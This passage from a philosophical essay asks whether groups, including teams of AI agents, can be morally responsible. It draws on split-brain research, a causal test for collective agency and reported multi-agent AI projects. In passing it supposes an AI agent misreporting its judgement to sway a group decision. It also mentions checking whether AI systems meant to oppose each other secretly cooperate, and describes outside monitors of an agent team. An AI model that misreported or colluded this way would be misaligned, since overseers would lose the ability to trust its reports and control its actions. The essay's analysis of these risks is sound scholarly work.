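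The story does not show that a colony like this is possible. Hofstadter describes how small groups of ants could form signals, and how those signals could combine into larger patterns that represent things in the world, much as he thinks happens in a brain. But he does not specify an organization that would let real ants keep a promise, and imagining one is weak evidence that it could exist, since people can also imagine impossible things.

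The story also includes everything that a rival theory of responsibility might require. Aunt Hillary enjoys company, so someone who thinks that blame requires feelings can agree that she is to blame for the picnic and say that her feelings are the reason. Testing that view would require a colony that could reason about its promises but felt nothing, and it is much less clear whether such a colony would be to blame.

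### Why choosing together is not enough

The honeybee swarm does not support the part requirement over the view that a whole needs the right capacities of its own. The case fits the part requirement, since neither the bees nor the swarm is responsible. But the swarm's own limitations are enough to explain why it is not responsible. It cannot judge what it does by moral standards or respond to criticism, and we would not blame a cow with the same limitations, whatever we thought about its parts.

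The swarm does show that parts without responsibility can make good decisions together without forming a responsible whole. It collects evidence from hundreds of scouts, resolves their disagreements, and acts on the result, yet it isn't a candidate for blame. The strong form survives this if it is the claim that responsibility depends on moral capacities and that organization can produce them. But we can't conclude that a team of AI agents could have the right organization just because it pools information and reliably settles on good plans, since a swarm does the same when it chooses between two boxes.

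## When many parts act under one control

Someone who accepts that neurons can make up a responsible person may still doubt that members can make up a responsible group. A brain is one connected system that controls one body, while a company consists of thousands of people who each control their own. On this objection, a group is just many controllers who sometimes cooperate, so the comparison with neurons fails whether or not the group can tell right from wrong.

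### Connected parts and commanded parts

The objection conflates integration with unity of control. Integration is how much the parts affect one another. A whole has unity of control when one set of aims and judgements determines what it does and can stop or correct any part. The two are easy to confuse because a healthy brain has a lot of both, but each can occur without the other.

Two hostile countries in an arms race are closely integrated. Each buys missiles because the other did, and you could not predict how many they will end up with by studying either country alone. But the pair has no aims of its own, and nothing in it can stop the race on behalf of both.

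Even a direct link between two brains does not necessarily create a single controller. Krista and Tatiana Hogan are twins whose brains are joined at the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses. There is some evidence that one twin can see what the other is looking at while her own eyes are closed. Schechter (2018) still counts them as two thinkers in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*.

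Suppose an engineer sets the timers of all the street lamps in a city. No lamp affects any other, so one can predict the whole city's lighting by checking each lamp's timer separately. Yet the engineer decides when every lamp is lit, and she can switch off any of them. The lamps are therefore under one control even though they are hardly integrated.

Unity of control matters more for responsibility than integration does. We blame people partly because they could have judged that they shouldn't do what they did and held back, and an arms race has nothing that could do this. Integration matters because control depends on it. The engineer cannot correct a broken lamp if she never hears about it. An agent's parts must be connected well enough for information about what they are doing to reach whatever judges it, and for the judgment to get back to them.

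### Rovane on where an agent begins and ends

The philosopher Carol Rovane argues that one set of aims and judgements can govern many bodies, because she thinks no agent comes ready-made, not even a human one. In her view, an agent is whatever deliberates from one rational point of view. To deliberate is to work out what it would be best to do, all things considered. Here "all things" means only the beliefs and values that the deliberator treats as its own, which together make up its point of view. A rational agent tries to remove contradictions among them, accept what follows from them, and rank its options consistently. It will often fail, but if it is committed to these standards, it can criticize itself for failing and answer others who criticize it.

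This account does not mention a body. Human beings normally develop a point of view from which they experience things and a bodily position from which they perceive and move. Rovane thinks a deliberative point of view differs from both, because it exists only where there is an effort to think things through together. People make this effort for projects that require it, such as building a house or training as a dancer. A project can require this effort within part of a human life, across a whole life, or across several lives at once.

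Rovane's main example is her own philosophy department deciding what to require of its doctoral students. Some members wanted two foreign languages, some wanted one, and some wanted a serious course in logic. Rovane wanted no fixed requirements except the dissertation. If they had voted on each item, the result might have been incoherent, because people often vote the same way for different reasons. If a student had asked why she had to learn German, the department could have told her only that the vote went that way.

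Instead, the members can consider everything relevant together and work out what it implies. Suppose the department drops the language requirement because a little German is useless and learning a lot takes too long. The members then have to ask whether the same is true of logic. They may reach a result that none of them would have chosen alone, but it now has a reason that a student can challenge.

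This requires more than voting on premises and accepting what follows, as that board does. The board's decisions are consistent, but its directors may have different reasons for agreeing that a danger is serious, so the board may be unable to say why it thinks so.

Rovane says that when she reasons from her department's point of view, that thinking is the department's and not hers, even though it happens in her head. On this view, the rest of her thinking belongs to an agent somewhat smaller than a human being. One human being can also contain several agents. For example, a girl from a traditional immigrant family in New York who attends an elite high school may reason from one set of commitments at home and another at school, without ever bringing the two together.

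List and Pettit disagree, holding that human beings remain agents in their own right whatever groups they join. Their view seems more plausible on this point. A barrister who works out the best defence for a client she dislikes reasons from aims she does not share, but she is still one agent and can give up the case. Rovane would presumably reply that the department's members are jointly carrying out a deliberation that belongs to none of them. But each member still decides whether to keep taking part. In Rovane's other example, the Manhattan Project, scientists pooled their findings to build the atomic bomb, and some of them left for reasons of conscience.

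This disagreement makes little difference to the objection. Whether or not the members remain whole agents, the department can have a point of view of its own, so having many bodies does not rule out unity of control. Rovane's view is harder to apply to AI because she denies that being committed to a standard is the same as being disposed to behave in a certain way. A defender of the strong form who describes organization only by its function would need to show that an AI collective could have commitments in her sense.

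### Members who can refuse or leave

The nurse's neurons have no plans of their own that might conflict with hers, but an employee can refuse an order, carry it out badly, or resign and take the client list. This independence sometimes weakens the group's control.

The board discussed earlier votes on premises and so installs a safety device that every director rejects. Director A accepts that the danger is serious, but thinks the device costs too much. If she pretends to think the danger is trivial, that premise loses by two votes to one, and the board does not install the device. Either of the other directors could do the same with a premise they accept. So the board makes a decision that every member rejects only if no member is willing to lie to prevent it.

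Moen (2023), in *Against Corporate Responsibility*, argues that because members can behave strategically, they control which attitudes their group forms. He concludes that the members are responsible for what the group does, and rejects the argument that the group itself must be. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks directors don't control their board's decision. It is less convincing for a company of ten thousand people, since lying strategically requires a fair idea of what everyone else will do.

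The argument also leads to a different conclusion if the members cannot be responsible for anything. If the directors are AI agents and one of them misreports its judgement to get its way, the collective has less control over what it decides, which counts against its being responsible. But the agent that lied cannot be responsible either, so if anyone is, it is probably the people who built or deployed the system.

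Refusal can also strengthen a group's control. Suppose a hospital forbids its staff to use unlabelled vials, and a manager tells a nurse to use one anyway. If she refuses, the hospital's judgement prevails over the manager's. A person's arm muscles cannot do this, because they cannot notice that a movement goes against what the person decided last week.

Members can also deal with situations that nobody planned for. If the captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* had refused to sail until somebody checked the bow doors, he would have served the company's aims better than its standing orders did.

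So it matters whose aims a refusal serves and how the group can respond. A group keeps control if it can treat the refusal as a reason to change course, or give the job to someone else when the refusal is unreasonable, but not if any member can stop it for private ends. Members leaving is a smaller problem, because companies replace their staff and survive. It would be more serious if everyone left at once, which the cells in the nurse's motor cortex cannot do.

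Able members may therefore improve a group's control, but they also weaken the case for the strong form. The nurse refuses because she understands what the wrong drug could do to a patient. If hospitals correct themselves only through people like her, their control depends on responsible members, which is roughly how Storrs-Fox explains the responsibility of companies. An AI agent could block a harmful order without understanding the harm, as a fuse cuts off a dangerous current. In a collective of such agents, the understanding would have to come from how they work together.

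### Two hands that give different answers

The objection also assumes that each person is under one control. An operation for severe epilepsy makes this doubtful. To reduce seizures, surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Each half mainly receives information from the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand. In most people, the left half controls speech.

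In a classic test that Schechter describes, a patient stares at the middle of a screen while the word KEY flashes on the left and RING on the right. He says he saw "ring". When asked to choose a matching picture, he picks a ring with his right hand and a key with his left. He does not pick the keyring with either hand.

A split-brain patient known as Joe saw the word "Texas" on his left and drew a cowboy hat with his left hand, but could not say why. In another experiment, he saw a digit on his left and guessed at it aloud, while his left hand pointed up or down to show whether to guess higher or lower, until he said the right number. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Split-Brain* that Joe may have known the number all along and used the guessing and pointing to find the word for it, even though the exchange looks like a game between two people.

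Schechter argues that each of these patients has two minds and contains two thinkers, but is one person. Her case for two thinkers rests on how mental states affect each other. Normally, seeing a key leads directly to the belief that there is a key. In these patients, what the right half sees mostly reaches the left half indirectly. For example, the left hand points to the picture of the key, the left half sees it pointing, and the patient infers that the word must have been "key", just as you could infer what a stranger had seen by watching them point.

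Schechter argues that each patient is one person because of how the patients think of themselves. The thinker that talks uses "I" for whatever either hand does. It may say "I must have done it unconsciously", but never "he did it". People normally tell themselves apart from others partly by which body moves when they want it to, but these two thinkers share a body. Schechter also argues that a person must be able to see themselves as the object of someone else's attention. Neither thinker can see itself as the object of the other's attention, so neither can be embarrassed in front of the other. She concludes that the two together make up one person, whom she calls "a kind of group entity".

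If she is right, a responsible person can contain two centres of control. This supports the strong form only weakly, because the half that talks can probably follow a moral argument by itself and so may be a responsible part.

### How divided the patients are

The patients usually get on fairly normally with other people, and some tests suggest that their minds are less divided than the classic results imply. According to de Haan and colleagues, they can use either hand to report that a light has flashed, and where, anywhere in the visual field. Several studies found that their perception was more divided than their actions. One agent may control the body but receive poorly integrated information, or two agents may have learned to coordinate. Surgery leaves some deeper connections in place, and one half of the brain can also cue the other through small movements of the eyes or face.

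*Split-Brain* proposes a way to test whether a split-brain patient has more than one mind. Researchers would ask the patient to choose freely among four options by imagining something, and would use a brain scan to read the choice made by each half of the brain. If the two halves' choices were unrelated, it would be hard to maintain that there was only one mind.

Theories of consciousness also disagree about these patients. Integrated information theory measures integration with a quantity called phi, and locates a conscious agent wherever phi reaches a peak. After the operation, each half is much more integrated within itself than with the other, so the theory implies two conscious agents. Recurrent processing theory does not require information to be integrated to belong to one mind, so it allows for a single conscious agent. *Split-Brain* mentions the suggestion that a split brain might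 contain one and a half points of view.

The split may also depend on how a patient does a task. *Visual integration across fixation* describes a patient who was very poor at matching two things shown on opposite sides, though he felt confident in his answers. When the task forced him to work deliberately and in sequence, he could combine what was shown on the two sides.

Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, tested a new group of patients. In one test, an experimenter touched a finger of a blindfolded patient, who then had to indicate the same spot on that hand or the matching spot on the other one. Guessing would be right 20% to 25% of the time. The patients got these numbers right:

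| Patient | Corpus callosum | Same hand | Other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| TJ | fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| NR | fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| LJ | fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| BT | about 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

When Bekir and colleagues put an object in TJ's left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing, though that hand could show exactly where somebody had touched it. They take their results as evidence against the claim that control of action stays unified after the operation. They tested only four people, some on very few trials.

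BT's result is the most relevant to groups. His doctors had left about a centimetre of fibres at the back, and he showed no sign of a split in any test, even the touch tests, which the team had expected him to fail. Two halves of a brain seem able to act as one through a small fraction of their usual connections, which suggests that a group need not be as densely connected as a brain to be under one control. But BT had six years to adapt before his first test, and half a brain is already a very capable system.

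### Ordinary inner conflict

People can lack unity without having had surgery. Schechter mentions people with addictions, who may quit, use and quit again within a few hours. They ask what is wrong with themselves rather than concluding that somebody else is sharing their body. Similarly, a father may resolve to be patient with his children and then shout at them at breakfast. We might blame him less if he had not slept, but we would not usually say that the shouting had nothing to do with him.

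An agent can therefore be responsible even if no one set of its aims always wins. Responsibility seems to require that the agent's considered judgement can win often enough for a lapse to count as the agent's own. Nobody can say exactly how often that is, for persons or for groups. If a company's head office could stop a plant from polluting but lets it carry on, the company resembles the father. If the plants ignore every order from head office, the company is more like a patient soon after the operation, when one hand may move outside the control of the person who is talking.

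So the objection fails if it requires perfect unity, because persons lack it too. But a crowd also has imperfect unity, and it is not an agent. Applying the reply to an actual group therefore requires a way to tell whether the group acts as a single agent.

### A causal test for collective agency

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes such a test. A group is a collective agent if a simpler model that treats it as one agent pursuing a goal correctly predicts what the group does, including what it would do if someone intervened. Pettit asks this kind of question about the people who formed a human chain when he asks what they would have done if there had been a life raft.

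The test compares two models. The detailed one has variables V for what each member does and what results, and it also represents how each member chooses. The simple one has fewer variables, V*. One function, τ, translates detailed outcomes into simple ones. Another, ω, translates interventions, such as a change in what a member wants. The simple model is valid if, for every intervention y that ω covers,

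distribution of τ(V) after y = distribution of V* after ω(y).

Changing the detailed system and then summarizing the result gives the same answer as summarizing the change and then running the simple model.

The simple model must also contain an agent. In the main version of the test, an agent is something that responds to its circumstances by choosing whatever gives the highest expected value of some goal. Even a rock meets this definition, because it maximizes a goal that gives every outcome the same score. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy, meaning how it acts on given inputs, differs between at least two sets of circumstances.

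### The actor and the critic

Their first example is an actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning. The actor chooses what to do, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The critic's goal is to predict accurately, while the actor's is to get a high prediction from the critic. Neither has the goal of maximizing the reward itself.

Suppose the system sends parcels by motorway or by side streets. Let s be the chance that a parcel arrives on time by a given route, r₁ the chance of a reward if it is on time, and r₀ the chance if it is late. An accurate critic gives each route the score

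q = s·r₁ + (1 − s)·r₀.

Let r₁ be 0.9 and r₀ be 0.1. If s is 0.7 for the motorway and 0.2 for the side streets, their scores are 0.66 and 0.26, so the actor takes the motorway. If roadworks then reduce s for the motorway to 0.1, the critic lowers the motorway's score to 0.18 and the actor switches to the side streets. A single agent that wanted the reward would have made the same two choices.

The paper proves that this holds whatever the probabilities are, so the simple model with one reward-seeking agent is valid. Zachary Kenton and colleagues had suggested such a model in 2023 without showing why it was valid. The critic and actor together pursue the reward, even though the critic would meet its own goal just as well if every parcel came late, as long as it had predicted this, and the actor would meet its goal if the scores were far too high.

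The match depends on the critic working properly. If someone rigged the critic to favour the side streets regardless of the outcome, the actor would follow its scores, and the simple model would make the wrong prediction. The proof does not cover this intervention, because the simple model has no critic.

Two agents can share a goal without acting as one agent. In another of the paper's examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both get 1 point if they both choose 0, 2 points if they both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both. But two separate agents can get stuck at 0, because neither gains by switching alone. They would act as one agent if each correctly assumed that the other would adapt, and chose accordingly.

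### When fixed parts cannot form an agent

The paper also gives conditions under which a group is not a collective agent. Its Proposition 16 applies when the simple model is valid and every intervention on it corresponds to some intervention on the detailed system. A candidate for agency in the simple model is then not a non-trivial agent if two conditions both hold:

- The translation of the candidate's inputs is one-to-one, so that it never merges different detailed inputs into one simple input.
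- The parts that make up the candidate have independent mechanisms. Each part follows a fixed policy, whatever the policies of the other parts and however the rest of the system works.

If the parts' policies are fixed, a change elsewhere in the system does not alter how they respond to any given input. Since the translation keeps all inputs distinct, the whole's response to each input also stays the same. The whole's policy therefore never changes, so the whole is not a non-trivial agent, whose policy must change.

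To see why the first condition matters, suppose that blinds always close for snow and open for rain, but the simple model records both as "wet". If the climate changes so that most wet days are snowy, the blinds will seem to have changed their policy for wet days, even though their rule is the same.

So the proposition rules out one way an agent might appear unexpectedly. Parts with fixed policies cannot form a whole that adapts its policy to new circumstances, unless the description of the whole's inputs leaves something out. Such parts may still react to what happens, as the blinds do. The result does not apply to the actor and critic, because each changes its policy when the roads or the other part changes. It also does not show that simple parts can never form an agent, since neurons change how they respond to one another as a person learns.

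### Five countries voting on pollution

Most groups will match the simple model only roughly, so the paper also measures how well it predicts. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 5 countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen gets some benefit from their own country's pollution, but loses from too much of it and from the world's total. If q is their country's pollution and Q the total, citizen i values the outcome at

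aᵢq − bᵢq² − dᵢQ².

The interventions reduced aᵢ, a citizen's benefit from pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. The simple model replaced each country's citizens with one agent, whose goal had the same form as a citizen's. A neural network learned from 1,000 interventions how changes in the citizens' preferences translate into changes in the country's. The model was then tested on predicting pollution after 500 new interventions. The baseline always predicted no change in pollution.

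Each country used one of three voting systems. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country picks the level with the greatest total value to them. Under median voting, it picks the middle vote. Under random dictatorship, one randomly chosen citizen decides.

| Voting system | Error of the baseline | Error of the one-agent model | Change in error |
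|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | −95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | +9.3% |

The VCG result follows partly from the setup. The sum of the citizens' values has the same form as the country's goal, so the one-agent model is exactly right for VCG, and the remaining error comes from estimating it. The median result is more informative, because nothing guaranteed that a median vote would behave like one agent with a goal of that form.

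The random dictator shows why control has to stay unified over time. Each draw picks one person to decide for the whole country, but the next may pick someone who wants something else, so the country has no stable aims for the model to represent. The poor result shows only that this method did not find a good one-agent model, and one may still exist.

Jørgensen and colleagues developed the test because they worry that several AI systems might accidentally form an agent with goals that none of the systems has. They suggest using it to check whether AI systems that are supposed to argue against each other are secretly cooperating, but they have not yet tried this.

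The test measures agency but not responsibility. It also gives only partial evidence of unity of control, because a group could behave predictably like one agent yet be unable to stop a member that went wrong. The actor and critic pass the test perfectly, but they could do so while sending every parcel through a school playground. Nobody could get them to see that this was wrong, since only a change in the roads or the rewards would alter their route.

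## How AI agent collectives are organized, compared with brains and swarms

Whether a team of AI agents acts as one agent depends on how someone arranged it. To compare three common arrangements, suppose a flood closes a hospital's outpatient wing, and AI agents must find 400 patients new appointments at other clinics by Friday. The hospital wants the sickest patients to get the earliest appointments.

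### An orchestrator and its workers

An orchestrator is an AI agent that divides a task, assigns the pieces to other agents and combines their results. Here the hospital gives it the patient list and the rule about the sickest patients. It ranks the patients, starts twenty worker agents, and sends each one twenty names and a deadline. The workers search the clinics' booking systems and report the open slots they find. If two workers report the same slot, the orchestrator gives it to the sicker patient and tells the other patient's worker to look again.

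The workers don't need to know the rule, because the orchestrator applies it. The orchestrator can also end a worker's run or ignore its results, while a worker can only refuse or report a problem.

AI models do not normally change while they work. An agent keeps track of its current job through text, such as its instructions, the messages it has received and its own notes. When the agent stops, any unsaved text is lost. If a worker fails halfway, the orchestrator can start another and give it the same twenty names. If the orchestrator fails, the ranking and the plan are lost unless it saved them.

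Osmani (2026), in *Claude Code Swarms*, describes a version of this design in Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. A lead agent delegates to teammates, who research, debug and build in parallel. Programmers call such teams swarms, but in the comparison with insects the word means nearly the opposite, a collective whose behaviour arises from local interactions, with no shared judgements that govern the parts.

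The orchestrator gives the team unity of control, but it does so by concentrating control in one member, which is awkward for the compositional argument. No single neuron in the nurse's brain holds her aims and directs the others. If the orchestrator does all the judging, it is the natural candidate for blame, and the workers are its tools. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) also advises developers on when to use fewer subagents and how to move their work into the main agent. One agent then does what the team did, and it would be odd if this change decided whether anything was to blame for a mistake.

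A defender of the strong form would have a better example in an orchestrator that cannot act alone, such as one that needs a reviewing agent to approve every schedule. Neither agent would then settle the outcome by itself, just as neither the actor nor the critic did when they chose delivery routes.

### Equal agents and a shared board

Now suppose there is no orchestrator. The hospital puts the 400 names on a board, which is a file or database that all twenty agents can read and change. It writes "sickest first" at the top. Each agent claims the sickest unclaimed patient, books an appointment and marks the patient as done. One agent adds a note that the Northside clinic has no lift. Another reads the note and moves a wheelchair user it had booked there to another clinic.

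In this design, the aim is written on the board. Any agent can object to what another has done, but the objection isn't binding unless a rule on the board makes it so, such as a ban on booking at a clinic while a warning about that clinic is open. The hospital could replace all twenty agents overnight, and the new ones could continue the work after reading the board.

Biologists call this kind of coordination stigmergy. Animals leave traces in their surroundings that guide what other animals do next. The army ants that marched in a circle were following such traces, but an AI agent can leave more informative ones. If it writes "tried this clinic on Tuesday, no slots until March", the next agent can notice that the team is repeating work.

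A board is easy to corrupt, though. If one agent changes "sickest first" to "quickest first", the others may follow the new rule without asking where it came from. Nor does sharing a board make its users into one agent. Grinbaum (*The Hermon Moment*, 2026) argues that conventions which agents develop on a message board can come to constrain them, while the group still has porous boundaries, no unified way of deciding and no responsibility as a person.

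### Agents with different owners

In the third arrangement, the hospital only announces that the wing has closed. Each patient's personal assistant agent then negotiates with the clinics' booking agents. By Friday most patients have an appointment, but a man with a sore knee has an earlier one than a woman with a suspicious lump because his agent contacted forty clinics and hers contacted three.

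No agent was trying to put the sickest patients first, so none failed at it. The owners can stop only their own agents, and they keep separate records, so nobody has a record of the whole episode. If one patient switches to a different assistant, it has little effect on the rest.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings, with everyday tasks such as ordering food for a group. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped when agents shared a budget. Blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped with the food orders. The leader added some unity of control, while the block on ordering only made the agents better informed about one another.

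Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests why an orchestrator helps. Agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, sending a clear request and getting back a clear result, but they have trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear place in a hierarchy.

### The same points in a brain and a honeybee swarm

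| | Where the aims are | Who can stop whom | What remains afterwards | If someone replaces one part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator and workers | In the orchestrator's instructions | The orchestrator can stop any worker | Whatever somebody saved | Little changes, unless it is the orchestrator |
| Shared board | On the board | Any agent can object, and the board's rules settle whether that stops anyone | The board | Little changes |
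| Different owners | With each owner | Owners can stop only their own agents | Separate records | Little changes |
| Brain | Spread across connections between neurons | The person can hold back a movement | Changed connections | Losing one neuron rarely matters |
| Honeybee swarm | In the bees' inherited responses | Scouts can stop dancers, but no bee can call off the whole search | What individual scouts remember | Little changes |

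Collectives whose agents have different owners are the least unified. Even the scouts in a honeybee swarm have more in common, since they are all looking for a home for the same swarm.

The shared board is the most like a brain, because no part is in charge and the aims survive the loss of any part. But a warning on the board has no effect until an agent reads it, unless the software sends new warnings to every agent or refuses bookings while a warning is open. By contrast, if the nurse suddenly remembers that she has not read the label, the memory can interrupt what her hand is doing.

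The board may still be part of the collective's mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of the memory of a man with Alzheimer's disease if he relies on it as other people rely on what they remember. By that standard, the board could be the collective's memory if agents consult it before every step, but not if they seldom open it.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

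Real teams often mix these designs. In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Wiles had published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic reports that the agents took 11 days, proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of Lean.

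In several earlier attempts, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform for this kind of work. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab whose members helped build Prove2Me, describes the platform's central idea as a unified tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs.

On Prove2Me, a shared board, agents worked on a strict tree of statements with the theorem at the top. An agent could split a statement into smaller ones that together imply it, and other agents could look up which unproved pieces were ready to work on. Once the pieces had proofs, the platform marked the larger statement as proved too. A newcomer could therefore find both the aim and the plan in the tree.

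Agents could also stop one another's mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, they usually checked that a statement was true as written before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false statements early. Lean also rejected any proof that did not work, even if the agents thought it was correct.

Replacing an agent could still have slowed the work. On the tenth day, one agent took over a step that another had expected to take weeks, and finished it in just over two hours. It explained that a proof it had written two days earlier already contained the hard part. A new agent would have had to find that proof and realize that it was useful.

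The team was much less integrated than a brain. Agents proved each statement in isolation, and about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word. More than 300 files contain the same basic lemma.

### How much people did

Humans wrote no mathematics during the run, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. Tianyi Peng, the researcher who directed the run, occasionally told the agents what to prioritize, such as finishing a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon.

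But people contributed much of the organization. Peng and his collaborators designed Prove2Me, and the agents' own ways of working together had broken down without it. The agents also followed a published simplification of Wiles's proof and adapted 106 files from two existing Lean projects.

A later experiment removed the platform and the researcher. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers that reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. The team wrote about a third as much text as in the earlier experiment, and its proof was a seventh as long. The lead divided the work, and the agents used an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and log what they had finished. So the team had both an orchestrator and a board, and had to work out for itself how to use them.

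This time, people directed more of the work in advance. They gave the agents a list of 60 statements to prove, 59 of which were intermediate steps toward the theorem. They also supplied a one-sentence sketch of the approach, the definitions and 47 lemmas from the first proof. They decided there would be a lead, and the software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left, each with encouragement to keep going. The agents also ran on a newer model, so the shorter time does not show that the new organization was better.

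Some of the controls that could stop the team were outside it. One program checked every command and file change before it took effect, and another separately reviewed the team's actions. The lead could presumably redirect a helper that was wasting its time. But if only an outside filter can stop a harmful act, the control belongs to whoever installed the filter, whereas the nurse can stop herself.

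Smaller teams have also worked with little supervision. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Without active human intervention, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system's kernel. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000.

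These tasks had a clear test of success. Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, and a compiler either builds Linux or fails. With such a test, a group can correct itself quite well even if its own judgement is poor. The hospital's agents would have no comparable test of whether they had treated a patient unfairly.

### Members that are copies of one another

On the fifth evening of the Fermat run, three agents noticed within twenty-five seconds of one another that the platform had marked an important theorem as proved. One called it "the milestone the whole day was about", and another called it "the milestone tonight aimed at". These lines come from the agents' reasoning as they worked, not from messages, so the similarity probably came from their shared training and plan.

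Agreement between copies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between people who think independently. Suppose a reviewer misses one false statement in ten. If three reviewers make their mistakes independently, all three miss the same false statement with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one time in a thousand. If they have exactly the same blind spots, all three miss it one time in ten, and adding a thousand more copies would not help.

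Real copies fall somewhere in between. On the last day of the run, one agent accepted a false lemma, and another agent running the same model found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about.

The members of brains and swarms also share origins. The neurons in a brain have nearly the same genes, and the worker bees in a hive are sisters or half-sisters. But AI agents can all hold the same mistaken view about whether to read the label before they have communicated, which the nurse's neurons cannot do because a neuron has no views.

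Copies can also act together without communicating. The two agents described earlier score highest if both choose 1 but can get stuck at 0. If each knows that the other is a copy, it may expect the other to reach the same conclusion, and so choose 1 itself. Jørgensen and colleagues note that such cases may call for a different standard of rational choice from the one in their main test, which takes the other agent's policy as given.

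Agents can act alike without unity of control. If twenty copies of a model all refuse to book patients at a clinic with a bad safety record, they may do so because the company that trained the model made it cautious. They would then be like street lamps that come on together because an engineer set them to the same time. To count as the collective's own, a judgement would have to affect the members in a way that their shared training alone does not, such as by changing what a member does when its first reaction was different.

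### Measuring whether a group is more than its parts

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), Christoph Riedl proposed a way to tell an integrated group of language models from a mere collection. The method relies on synergy, information that several parts carry together but none carries alone.

Flip two fair coins, A and B, and let M be whether they match. Seeing one coin tells you nothing about M, but seeing both settles it. If I(X; Y) is how much X tells you about Y, measured in bits, then

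I(A; M) = 0, I(B; M) = 0 and I(A, B; M) = 1.

Riedl applied the idea to change over time. The group has synergy if the agents' present states together predict what comes next better than any one of those states does alone.

His groups played a guessing game. Each agent names a number, and the group succeeds if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot talk to one another, and they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose ten agents are 10 below the target and each adds 2. They are now 10 above it, and if each subtracts 2, they are back where they began. To stop overshooting, they have to behave differently from one another, which is hard for agents that are copies of one another.

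Groups that received only the basic instructions showed strong synergy over time, but their members coordinated little with one another. In other groups, each agent received a persona, a short description of a character to play, and the agents then differed from one another in stable ways. A third set received personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Their members still differed, but their guesses also complemented one another in ways that served the group's goal.

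So the way people prompt the agents can make a group more integrated. But a group can have synergy without unified control. The groups with basic instructions had plenty of synergy but little coordination, and even the best-coordinated groups had nothing that could overrule a member.

Another way to test a group is to compare it with the same kind of agents working alone. 冷眸 (2026), in *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, a Chinese account of Anthropic's multi-agent experiments, describes 45 agents that shared a forum while they looked for flaws in 15 software projects. They found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the group produced about four times as much text, and about half of the flaws it found were outside the folders that the separate agents were told to search. Within the same folders, the two approaches were about equally efficient per flaw.

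The two sets of finds had only 12 flaws in common, so the group did look in different places. Its agents chose their own focus and gradually specialized. This is some evidence of organization that nobody designed in detail, though it also fits a swarm, whose scouts spread out over a forest without a plan.

Groups did worse when each agent held only some of the facts needed for a decision. According to 冷眸, most struggled to combine what they knew, and even the best chose correctly only about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent with all the facts could. The agents had to work out how different facts bore on one another, which is harder than the job of honeybee scouts, who each only have to advertise how good one site is. A group that cannot combine what its members know may cause a disaster they could have prevented, as happened when nobody told the pilot of the flight to Mount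 Erebus that his route had changed.

### Members that can talk about right and wrong

AI agents can also use moral language, which no neuron or ant can. On the last day of the Fermat run, the agent that had approved the false lemma began its report with "One correction I owe you". That evening, another agent objected to a different lemma. The reviewer that had approved that lemma rechecked its own argument, found the mistake and decided to post a correction promptly.

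Unlike a bee's stop signal, the objection came with a reason, which the reviewer could check and might have rejected. On a shared board, such an exchange can also affect the whole team's work, because everyone who later relies on the lemma will see the corrected version. In this respect, a team of AI agents is much more like a company than a bee colony.

The mistakes were mathematical, so they don't show how AI teams behave when the reasons are moral. The word "owe" is also weak evidence, because Claude learned from text in which people apologize to colleagues.

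Moral language also makes the comparison with neurons less exact. If an AI agent understands what it says about right and wrong, it may itself be fit to be responsible, in which case the collective has a responsible member. If it does not understand, its words might still affect what the collective does. One agent could post that the schedule is unfair to the sickest patients, another could check this against the hospital's rule, and a third could redo the bookings. The strong form requires such exchanges to amount to moral understanding in the collective, even though no agent has any. Passing a complaint along is not enough, because a smoke alarm connected to a sprinkler also passes along a signal that something is wrong.

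Language also gives a collective a way to answer for itself afterwards, which a swarm lacks. About two weeks after the Fermat run, someone asked Claude about the proof. Claude called it "ours" and listed its faults, including that it was repetitive and unreadable as mathematics. But a new copy that had taken no part in the work could have read the files and given the same list. And a team that has disbanded cannot keep the commitments that Pettit expects of a group that speaks for itself, even if another copy of the same model makes promises on its behalf.

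## How AI agent collectives respond to moral reasons

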